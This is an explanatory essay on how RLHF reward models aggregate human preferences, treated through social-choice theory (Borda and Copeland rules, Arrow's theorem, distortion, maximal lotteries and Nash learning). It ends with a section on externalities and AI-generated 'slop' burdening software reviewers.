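A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in eighteenth-century France. A's fitted reward is set to 0 in the table because only the gaps between rewards matter. B comes first, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. The fitted gap implies that B would win 63% of its comparisons with A, but it actually wins 45%.

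### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved in general that if a reward model can give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

To see why, write p(i, j) for the share of raters who prefer response i to response j, and q(i, j) for the share that the fitted scores predict. The loss on this pair is

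loss = −p(i, j) log q(i, j) − (1 − p(i, j)) log(1 − q(i, j))

As i's score rises, this loss changes at the rate q(i, j) − p(i, j). A small increase in the score therefore raises the loss if the model predicts too many wins for i and lowers it if the model predicts too few.

Now add up these rates over all of i's opponents. At the best fit, no small change to i's score can reduce the total loss, so the rates must sum to zero:

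sum of q(i, j) over all j = sum of p(i, j) over all j

Each response's total predicted wins therefore match its total actual wins, though not pair by pair. In the example, the model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time. The actual rates are 45% and 100%, which have the same average, 72.5%.

To compare two responses, we credit every response with half a win against itself. This adds the same amount to every total, and all responses now face the same list of opponents, so a response with a higher fitted score always has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual totals match, the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

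The proof assumes that the developer has enough comparisons to know every p(i, j). If some responses always beat all the others, the gaps between fitted scores would grow without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking. If the developer samples some responses more often than others, the theorem still holds, but each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

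The disagreement can also come from the instructions people follow when they choose. Anthropic's data combine choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both doesn't receive the instruction as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply above a safe one 4% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25% for one trained on both. The experiment shows that pooling the data produced a compromise between two standards without anyone deciding how much each should count, though it doesn't isolate Borda's rule from other causes.

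### Broad approval and majority support

B wins because every rater puts it first or second, while 45 put A last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which three of five people like blue best, but red wins because the other two put blue last.

A reasonable case for B is that it leaves nobody with their least favourite answer, which people who have to share one chatbot may value more than giving a narrow majority its first choice. The usual objection, as Halpern and colleagues explain, is that Borda's rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Which outcome is better depends partly on how much the two groups care, and the comparisons don't record that.

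Training the policy then magnifies B's lead. If the base model writes all three responses equally often, the policy formula gives these shares:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | under 1% |

So when β is 5, a majority of raters would see their favourite answer only 7% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing of a policy's responses under strong optimisation "preference collapse".

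It can happen even when the reward model matches the raters perfectly, as in the earlier example of the two lost-cat notices. A developer can limit this by optimising less strongly, but that also keeps the policy closer to the base model on questions where the raters agree.

### Near-duplicates

Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. C contains no information that B lacks, but B wins every comparison with it. B takes the lead once C makes up more than a tenth of the responses from which the developer draws pairs.

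The mix of responses matters in practice because language models tend to give the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the comparisons depends on the base model's tendencies and the developer's sampling, and neither shows what raters prefer.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that adding a near-copy of a response in reward learning should barely change the existing scores, and that the copy should score about the same as the original. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement. Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so a response in a crowded region gets a small weight. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

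Suppose J beats K 60% of the time and L 65% of the time, while K beats L 80% of the time. J has a Borda score of 0.625 and K has 0.6. If an exact copy of L is added, K leads J by 0.667 to 0.633, because K beats L more often than J does and that advantage now counts twice. Giving L and its copy half the usual weight each puts J back in front.

However, the same remedy doesn't restore A's win in the high-street example. If B and C share the weight of one distinct answer, A gets one half and B and C get one quarter each. B still leads A, by 0.60 to 0.525. The guarantee assumes that raters split almost evenly between near-copies, but here all 100 prefer B to C. A small difference in wording can make a response clearly worse, and weights based on distance don't reflect that.

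The developer must also choose how to measure distance, usually by having a model convert each response into a list of numbers. "The council should close the street" and "The council should not close the street" differ by only one word, so a measure based on wording could treat them as near-copies and reduce the weight of both, even though they are opposite answers. A measure based on meaning would separate them, but someone would still have to decide which differences in meaning matter.

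Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on AI-generated answers to a single prompt, with AI models acting as raters. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted version's. The test supports the theory, but one prompt isn't enough to show how much near-copies affect reward models in use.

### Majority-vote labels

A developer who, before training, keeps only the majority's choice on each pair changes the voting rule. A's 55% majorities over B and C are each recorded as 100%. The theorem still applies, but to the new labels, so a response's score now depends on how many opponents it beats by majority, which is Copeland's rule. A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

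Copeland's rule doesn't take into account the size of a majority. It counts A's 55–45 win over B the same as B's 100–0 win over C, and gives no weight to the 45 raters who put A last. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI systems use majority labels, discarding the minority's choices as noise.

The number of raters per pair can decide which response wins, because a few raters are not enough to make the switch complete. If the developer picks three raters at random for each comparison and keeps the majority choice, A wins about 57% of its comparisons with B and with C, but B still has the higher Borda score. A would overtake B only with 19 or more raters per comparison.

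### Contradicting a unanimous choice

When every rater prefers B to C, an unrestricted fit always gives B the higher score. Anyone who prefers C to some other response also prefers B to it, so B does at least as well as C against every other response. But a real reward model computes scores from a limited set of features, which lets it score responses that nobody has rated but prevents it from setting each response's score independently.

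*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can contradict a unanimous choice. The paper studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It assumes that each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features. Any one rater's weights would therefore respect every unanimous choice, but the standard fitting method can still fail to find weights that do.

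For example, suppose a reward model can detect only warmth and clarity. Of 100 raters, 60 score a reply by adding its warmth and its clarity. The other 40 dislike warmth, and score a reply by subtracting its warmth from half its clarity.

| Reply | Warmth | Clarity | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 50 | 150 | −75 |
| X | 50 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
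| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups value clarity, so all 100 raters prefer Y to Z. But if the developer compares every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit adds about 0.056 to the score for every 10 points of warmth and subtracts about 0.009 for every 10 points of clarity, so it ranks Z above Y.

The other five comparisons cause this. Each splits 60 to 40, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. W is so much warmer than Y and Z that a weight on warmth large enough for the other pairs makes W's lead over these two too big. W is also the only reply with much clarity, so a small penalty on clarity reduces its lead. The penalty puts Y and Z in the wrong order, but they differ by only one point of clarity, so the mistake adds very little to the loss.

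Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say the result holds once it is corrected. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the problem can also occur with somewhat more flexible reward models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limits on its size and weights.

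Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to written principles instead. If a developer trains on judgements of helpfulness and toxicity, for example, a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher score. Nobody has shown how often this happens in deployed reward models, which usually learn their features as well as the weights during training.

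All the proposed repairs have drawbacks. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method based only on majority choices can guarantee ranking one response above another whenever every rater prefers it, so majority labels don't help. Their own method fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could rank next without contradicting a unanimous choice. It works only if the features can express every rater's ranking.

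Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly and the differences are equally large. Even then, the fit can contradict majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's score and keep the corrections as small as possible. These don't carry over to new responses, so the researchers also developed a version that makes the linear part contradict fewer choices. On one set of real preference data, this version reduced conflicts with unanimous and majority choices by 16% compared with the standard linear fit.

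### Majority cycles

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as D, E, F; E, F, D; and F, D, E. Two-thirds prefer D to E, two-thirds prefer E to F, and two-thirds prefer F to D. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

No set of scores can match these choices. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a two-thirds win requires a score gap of about 0.69, so the three gaps around the circle would have to add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around any circle add up to zero. The Bradley–Terry fit gives D, E and F equal scores, just as it would if every rater had chosen at random.

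*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, setting ties aside, a cycle must exist whenever no response beats all the others by majority. When one response does beat all the others, a cycle can still exist among the rest. If many raters ranked three responses at random, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time, and more often with more responses. Real preferences aren't random, so this figure is only a point of reference.

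A reward model with too few features to distinguish D from F has no cycle to fit, but it also misses how they differ. Adding features captures the difference and exposes the cycle. Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and often found the lowest total error at an intermediate number of features. They measured how well scores predicted the raters' choices, but didn't test whether the resulting responses were better.

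### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who each rank all the options consistently, possibly with ties. The rule must produce a consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

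- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- **Independence:** the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. In the high-street example, suppose the 45 raters who like B best move C from second place to last, below A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's Borda score rises from 0.55 to 0.775 and A overtakes B. Deciding each pair by majority vote would meet all three conditions, but could produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

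*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that a rule that handles every combination of preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the right to decide certain matters for themselves.

These theorems give some support to the view that a model can't be aligned with everyone's preferences. Better raters and more data wouldn't help, because Arrow's theorem assumes complete knowledge of everyone's ranking. A company that says its model simply follows human preferences is leaving out that someone had to choose how to combine them.

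But the theorem rules out a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, and a developer may not need one. Suppose an odd number of raters each have an ideal length for an answer and like answers less the further they are from it. Majority preferences then never form a cycle, and ranking by majority meets all of Arrow's conditions. Independence is also open to dispute. A rater who puts C between B and A may see a bigger difference between B and A than one who ranks them next to each other, and a developer could reasonably want to use that information.

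Alignment also differs from an election in that a chatbot can give different people different answers and can choose among several answers at random. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how differences between the two settings may change what the theorems imply. But at least one difference makes the developer's task harder. Unlike an ordinary election, a reward model has to score options nobody has voted on, which is partly why it can contradict unanimous choices.

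It is therefore fair to call a neutral method for finding out what people collectively prefer "impossible", but the word is too strong for alignment if alignment means building a system that people who disagree can accept. Every such method lacks some desirable property, and developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss give up independence, often without having considered it.

### Tactical ratings

Raters who understand the rule can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of the 55 raters who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 0.725 to 0.545, and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of Borda's rule carries over to preference learning.

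Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences. A paid rater who judges a few anonymous pairs has little reason to misreport and is unlikely to succeed. The risk is greater where developers train on public votes, because an organised group can see which answers compete with its favourite and mark them down together.

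## Why comparisons do not show how much people care

Suppose 100 people choose between two responses, X and Y, and 60 of them pick X. The developer learns how many people prefer X, but not how much the choice matters to each person. The table shows two groups that would both vote this way. The value each person gets from a response is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | The 60 who pick X | The 40 who pick Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
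|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | X 0.6, Y 0.5 | X 0, Y 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Second group | X 1, Y 0 | X 0.5, Y 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

In the first group, the majority might find X slightly easier to read, while the other 40 can't use it. Welfare, the average value to everyone, is almost twice as high with Y. In the second group, it is more than three times as high with X. A method that uses only the votes can't distinguish the groups, so whichever response it picks will be wrong for one of them.

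Inconsistent choices provide some of the missing information. Someone who barely prefers X will sometimes pick Y, while someone who needs X almost never will. Researchers usually model this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately:

P(person picks X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (value of X − value of Y)))

The number k sets how closely choices follow values, and is separate from β, the strength of optimisation. When k is 5, a person in the first group's majority picks X only 62% of the time, while a person in its minority picks Y more than 99% of the time. X would win 38% of comparisons in the first group and 75% in the second, so the better response would win most comparisons in both groups.

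Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choices can't reliably identify the response with the highest welfare unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in value. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as that advantage grows. When k is 5, widening the gap in value from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability by 12 percentage points, but going from 0.9 to 1 raises it by less than half a point. Many weak preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones that add up to more.

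For example, suppose k is 4.6, which means people pick a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 just 1% of the time. Of 100 people, 19 value response V at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81 value V at 0 and every other response at 0.1. V wins about half its comparisons with each alternative, and the alternatives tie with each other, so V does not stand out in the votes. Yet its average value is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each alternative.

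Asking one person to compare the same two responses many times would show how strongly they prefer one, because the share of times they choose it reflects how much more they value it. Developers usually pool a few choices from each of many raters instead, and adding more raters wouldn't provide this information. Inferring the strength of a preference from repeated choices also assumes that people choose inconsistently because they care little. A rater who cares a great deal but often misreads the responses would look indifferent.

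### The worst-case loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver as little as half of what was possible. They assume unlimited comparisons, values between 0 and 1, and the same k for everyone. If each rater makes one comparison, they prove, no method can guarantee a distortion below

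(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

This minimum is 1.08 when k is 1, 2.34 when k is 4.6, and 5 when k is 10. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because inconsistency in their comparisons is the only evidence of how much they care.

The formula is a ratio of two slopes. Near a gap of zero, each extra unit of value raises the probability of a win by k/4, or 1.15 when k is 4.6. From 0 to 1, the average rise per unit is 0.49. Value spread in small amounts over many people can therefore move the vote up to 2.34 times as much as the same value concentrated in a few. The example of V comes close to this limit, since a method that can't distinguish V from many alternatives will almost always pick one of the others.

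Ordinary reward learning has more distortion than the minimum. It ranks responses by their Borda scores, which compare two responses indirectly, through how each does against all the others, so the same error can enter twice. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the policy's distance from the base model is not limited, reward learning's distortion is above the minimum and at most the minimum squared. This upper bound is about 5.5 when k is 4.6. Their result also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top model on such a leaderboard could provide less average value than one ranked below it.

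A limit on distance can make the loss much larger. Suppose k is still 4.6 and people's values are as follows.

| Response | Value to 96 people | Value to 4 people | Average | Wins against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If 99% of the responses in the comparisons are R, the fit gives Q a slightly higher score than P, although P wins 70% of their rare direct comparisons. This wouldn't matter if the policy could write R. But if the base model almost never writes R and the policy must stay near it, the policy can mostly shift only between P and Q, and it moves towards Q. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with k, and have no limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

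In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the base model writes. They study a version of reward learning that clips the scores to a fixed range. If the two sets of responses have the same distribution, the method's distortion is within a constant factor of the minimum. Otherwise it grows roughly in proportion to k times a measure of the mismatch. They conclude in their lay summary that reward learning doesn't usually fail just because users disagree. Developers who collect comparisons of the base model's own responses can therefore expect to avoid the worst losses. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses gives less protection.

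### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method reaches the minimum exactly by comparing whole policies with each other instead of scoring responses. It builds on a voting rule for cases where majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, 25 raters rank three responses D, E, F; 40 rank them E, F, D; and 35 rank them F, D, E. D beats E by 60 to 40, E beats F by 65 to 35, and F beats D by 75 to 25, so every response loses to another.

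A maximal lottery is a random mix of responses that no other response or mix beats on average. Here it is 30% D, 50% E and 20% F. Against D, the mix ties when it draws D, loses by 20 points when it draws E, and wins by 50 points when it draws F, so its average margin is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.2 × 50 = 0. Its average margin against E and F is also zero. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that response.

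Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer first trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The developer then trains the policy in a game against versions of itself, where the preferred response wins. A penalty keeps both players close to the base model. The goal is an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy allowed in the game.

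The allowed policies include the one with the highest welfare, which leads to the guarantee. Gölz and colleagues use the two slopes to show that

Nash policy's win rate − 1/2 ≤ (k/4) × its welfare − (σ(k) − 1/2) × best policy's welfare

where σ is the same Bradley–Terry curve as before. The left side can't be negative when the Nash policy plays the best one. The best policy's welfare is therefore at most (k/4) / (σ(k) − 1/2) times the Nash policy's, which is the minimum distortion again. The error enters only once because the two policies meet directly. The result holds whatever pairs people compared and however close the policy must stay to the base model.

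With a lottery, the same question can get different answers on different days, and neighbours may get different advice. This is harmless for dinner suggestions, and Halpern and colleagues point out that variety can be valuable in creative work. It is harder to accept when someone asks whether to appeal against a parking fine.

The lottery doesn't necessarily satisfy more people, either. In the example, F has the highest Borda score. A policy that always wrote F would give 35% of the raters their favourite and 25% their least favourite, while the lottery would on average give 34.5% their favourite and 34.5% their least favourite. The lottery does guarantee that no alternative would win more than half its comparisons against the lottery. It also gives minorities no special protection. In the high-street example, 55 of 100 raters put the closure first, so a maximal lottery would recommend the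 closure every time.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated each rating as a measure of how much the person valued that coffee, simulated one comparison per person, and measured welfare with ratings held out from training. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the welfare from the group's best fixed mix by the welfare from each method.

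For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with an even mix of the four coffees. Nash learning raised welfare in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups. The researchers' method, which serves different mixes to different groups, reduced the ratio to 1.08. All the methods had to stay fairly close to an even mix, which helps keep the ratios near 1.

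The even mix did well partly because none of the coffees was terrible. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played various personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong. The even mix scored 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group method. In the main versions of both tests, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, so the theory offered no guarantee, but the losses were modest.

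### Richer feedback

A developer can also ask each rater to make the same choice twice. As with the lost-cat notices, an even split could come from indifference or from strong views on both sides, and one choice from each rater can't show which. The second time, about half of the indifferent raters would switch, while hardly anyone with a strong preference would.

Halpern and colleagues describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover how values vary across a population. Raters don't need to see the same pair twice, because the models assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features, so choices on different pairs reveal the same weights. However, the developer must record which choices came from the same person.

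The developer must also be willing to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with several comparisons per rater, the minimum distortion applies to any method that rarely or never picks a response that loses a majority vote against each of the others. In the first group described at the start, Y has the higher welfare but loses the vote if everyone chooses reliably.

Choosing the best of three responses also reveals more than choosing between two. Suppose half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when raters see all three, nobody picks Y, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that such choices can identify people's values almost completely, under certain assumptions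 about the structure of those values.

Response times are another possible source of information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, and recording them takes no extra effort. People tend to take longer over close decisions, so a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. But a choice may also be quick because the responses being compared are short, or because the person reads fast or carelessly, and a developer would have to allow for all of these.

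Even detailed feedback can be hard to use efficiently. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues divide users into types with different values and look for a loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, to maximise average value. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same rater, they can partly correct DPO's error. If a rater of every type judges every pair, they can find a consistent loss, one that leads to the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

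Agreement between raters of different types can reveal the average strength of their preferences. Suppose one type values X 3 points more than Y on the Bradley–Terry scale and another values it 1 point less, so the average gap is 1. The odds of picking X are e³ to 1 for the first type and e⁻¹ to 1 for the second. Multiplying these odds shows that one rater of each type will both pick X about 7.4 times (e²) as often as they both pick Y. The logarithm of that ratio is 2, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap of 1. Pooling all the choices would instead give X 61% of the votes and a fitted gap of only 0.45.

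However, these two raters agree on the pair only 29% of the time, and the loss does not use their choices when they disagree. With more types, full agreement usually becomes rarer. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss of this direct kind can use the remaining data. To use all the data, a developer has to train separate reward models for the different types, which takes more compute and storage.

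### Comparing one person's values with another's

All these calculations add up different people's values, which makes sense only if 0.1 means the same for one person as for another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show this. Choices can't show it because they depend only on k multiplied by the gap in value. Someone with a gap of 0.2 and a k of 5 behaves exactly like someone with a gap of 0.1 and a k of 10. If the developer assumes the same k for everyone, decisive people will appear to care more. Asking for scores has a similar problem, since one person's 80 out of 100 may be another's 60.

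One could rescale the values so that each person's favourite response counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This gives everyone equal weight, but it removes differences in how much the choice matters to each person. In the first group, X would then win by 0.60 to 0.40. The case for Y depends entirely on judging that the choice matters much more to the minority.

That judgement needn't be precise. If Y replaces X, each of the 60 loses 0.1 and each of the 40 gains 1, so Y remains better unless the majority's stakes are more than 6.7 times as large as assumed. People make rough comparisons like this when they decide that a wheelchair ramp matters more than a nicer front door. A developer could look for evidence beyond the ratings, such as what each group uses the system for and what happens to them when an answer is useless. This may be enough to identify large differences in stakes, but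 probably not small ones.

### Average, egalitarian and Nash welfare

Even when people's values are comparable, a developer has to decide how to combine them. Average welfare is the usual choice. Egalitarian welfare counts only the person who is worst off. Nash welfare, which is a different idea from Nash learning, multiplies everyone's values together and so favours responses that leave nobody with very little. All three leave out a response's effects on people whose values aren't included in the calculation.

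| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.67** | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | **0.196** |
| U | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.091 |

A different response is best under each kind of welfare. S is best on average but nearly worthless to the third person. U is equally good for everyone but leaves the first two much worse off. T is a compromise between S and U.

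Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted or unweighted averages give the same ranking for every set of values that fits people's choices. For example, adding 0.5 to all of the third person's values doesn't change the gaps between them, so this person would make the same choices. The order of the averages also stays the same, but egalitarian welfare now favours T, and Nash welfare now favours S.

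Averages have a weakness too, because they depend on the scale of each person's values. Doubling the third person's values makes T the best on average but doesn't change the order under Nash welfare. If that person's k were also halved, their choices wouldn't reveal the doubling. Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the Bradley–Terry formula gives everyone the same scale.

The work on two comparisons per rater can handle egalitarian and Nash welfare because its models fix a zero point by assuming that a response with none of the features is worth nothing to anyone. In practice, a developer who wanted to protect the worst-off user would need a more meaningful zero point, such as getting no answer at all, and would have to ask people how each response compares with that.

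## Why content that everyone prefers can leave everyone worse off

A policy trained on people's ratings could leave every rater worse off, even if the raters are careful and consistent, agree with one another, and reveal exactly how much they value each response. A rating usually reflects what a response does for the rater, but the response may also affect other people. Economists call such an effect an externality if the person who causes it doesn't take it into account.

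### The argument and an example

The notices in capitals on the residents' message board can leave everyone worse off, even though each user prefers to receive them. Suppose the board has 100 users, and receiving a notice in capitals from an AI system instead of a plain one raises a user's welfare by 1 but lowers every other user's welfare by 0.02. If all 100 receive notices in capitals, each gains 1 and loses 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, and so ends at −0.98. If all receive plain notices, each stays at 0.

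| Users who receive S | Result for each of them | Result for each other user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −1.00 | −0.49 |
| 100 | −0.98 | – | −0.98 |

Each user is better off by 1 with S, whatever the others do. All 100 therefore prefer S, and would still prefer it after years with a crowded board.

The argument assumes that raters judge an item by its value to themselves, which is true of most ratings but not all. A user who taps the thumbs-up button is judging an answer to their own question, but a rater who is asked by a developer about harmlessness may well think about other people.

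The next premise is that some effects of content fall on others or arise only at scale. A loss of 0.02 is too small for anyone to detect from a single notice, and whether it matters depends on the size of the group. If only 40 people used the board, universal S would leave each of them at 0.22, which is better than plain notices. With 51 users they would break even, and with more they would be worse off. The notice and everyone's opinion of it are the same in all these cases. Sometimes the harm at scale falls on the person who gave the rating, as when their feed fills up with near-copies of a clip they found funny the first time.

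The last premise is that no rule for merging ratings can recover information that none of the ratings contains. Imagine a second group of 100 users who also gain 1 from S, but whose notices make nobody else worse off. The two groups give identical ratings, even if the developer asks for scores or repeats every comparison many times. If everyone gets S, each user in the second group ends up at 1 and each user in the first at −0.98. A rule that uses only the ratings must treat the groups alike, so it will be wrong for one of them. Borda's rule, majority vote, a maximal lottery and average reported value all select S. So does bridging, which scores content by approval from people who usually disagree, because everybody approves of S.

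So even unanimous, stable and well-measured preferences can mislead a developer about what is good for a group. The argument doesn't show how often this happens. Answering that takes experiments, because it depends on how large the harms are.

An ordinary A/B test could miss the problem too. If the developer gives S to five users, they end at 0.92 and the other 95 end at −0.10, so S appears better by 1.02. But S has lowered the average across all 100 users, which the comparison doesn't show because the harm falls on both groups.

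### How this differs from disagreement

When raters disagree, any choice gives some of them less than they wanted, and the developer has to decide between them. Richer feedback or a different voting rule may help, and a chatbot can often avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. Here, the 100 users have no conflict over the final result, since every user is better off when everybody has a plain notice than when everybody has S. Personalised answers would leave them all worse off, because every user would get S.

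The apparent unanimity comes partly from how developers record ratings. Each user's favourite outcome is to receive S while nobody else does, so the 100 users have 100 different favourites. The reward model's training data records only that users preferred S to the plain notice, not whose notice it was, so competing wishes look like one shared preference. Unanimity is a reasonable condition for a voting rule when all voters are ranking the same outcomes for the group. It can select an outcome that all of them would vote against when it is applied to items that each person receives separately.

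### Slop in software projects

Software development is a real example. Developers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which someone else reviews before accepting it. AI tools have made these changes much quicker to write, but a person still has to check them.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed how developers discuss this. In September 2025 they searched three Reddit forums and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for the exact phrase "ai slop", and collected 1,154 posts from 15 threads and pages of results. Claude Code, an AI tool, labelled the posts using 15 codes, such as the burden on reviewers and damage to codebases, and one of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234. The most common topic was the forces that encourage slop, such as rewards for the number of contributions, which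 appeared in 256 of the 978 coded posts.

Reviewers said they were the first people to read the code they were reviewing. Some said colleagues were using them to find faults in AI output, intending to paste the review comments into the next prompt. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers.

The researchers interpret these complaints as a tragedy of the commons. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968 with the example of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but they all share the damage from overgrazing, and together they ruin the pasture. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. The comparison is the researchers' own, although The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"* attributes it to the developers.

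The sample was bound to be critical, because people who write "AI slop" usually already think there is a problem. The researchers also left out a sixteenth document because it was about using AI successfully. They don't claim that their figures represent developers in general, and they didn't measure how much time anybody lost or saved. The study is therefore good evidence that AI-written contributions can burden reviewers, but it can't show that this burden outweighs the benefits, as it does in the S example.

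The match with S is closest inside a team whose members both write and review code, because each member saves time on their own changes but loses time reviewing everyone else's. The match is weaker when a stranger sends a report to an open-source project and never reviews anything. The stranger saves time and the volunteers who maintain the project lose it, so their interests conflict. Ratings from contributors alone would not show that conflict.

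Better AI output doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a follow-up paper, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), Baltes and colleagues discuss curl, a widely used data transfer program. The project stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 because reviewers were spending too much time on plausible but unfounded AI-generated ones. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said that reports of invented problems had largely disappeared, but that accurate reports written with AI still arrived in large numbers and often ran to hundreds of lines. Stenberg doesn't call these reports slop, since they identify real problems, but the researchers consider their padding slop.

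Different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security mailing list. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Any one of those reports could deserve a high rating by itself, but the tenth report of the same bug adds almost nothing, and somebody still has to read enough of it to recognize it as a duplicate.

One reply is that people will soon stop checking code. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI employee predicts AI-generated code will go without manual review, and that the resulting failures will be harder to debug but will eventually be fixed. If so, reviewers would have less work, but users would have to deal with any extra failures until they were fixed. Baltes and colleagues argue that total review time will grow with the number of contributions as long as a person must approve some part of each one.

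### Raters who care about other people

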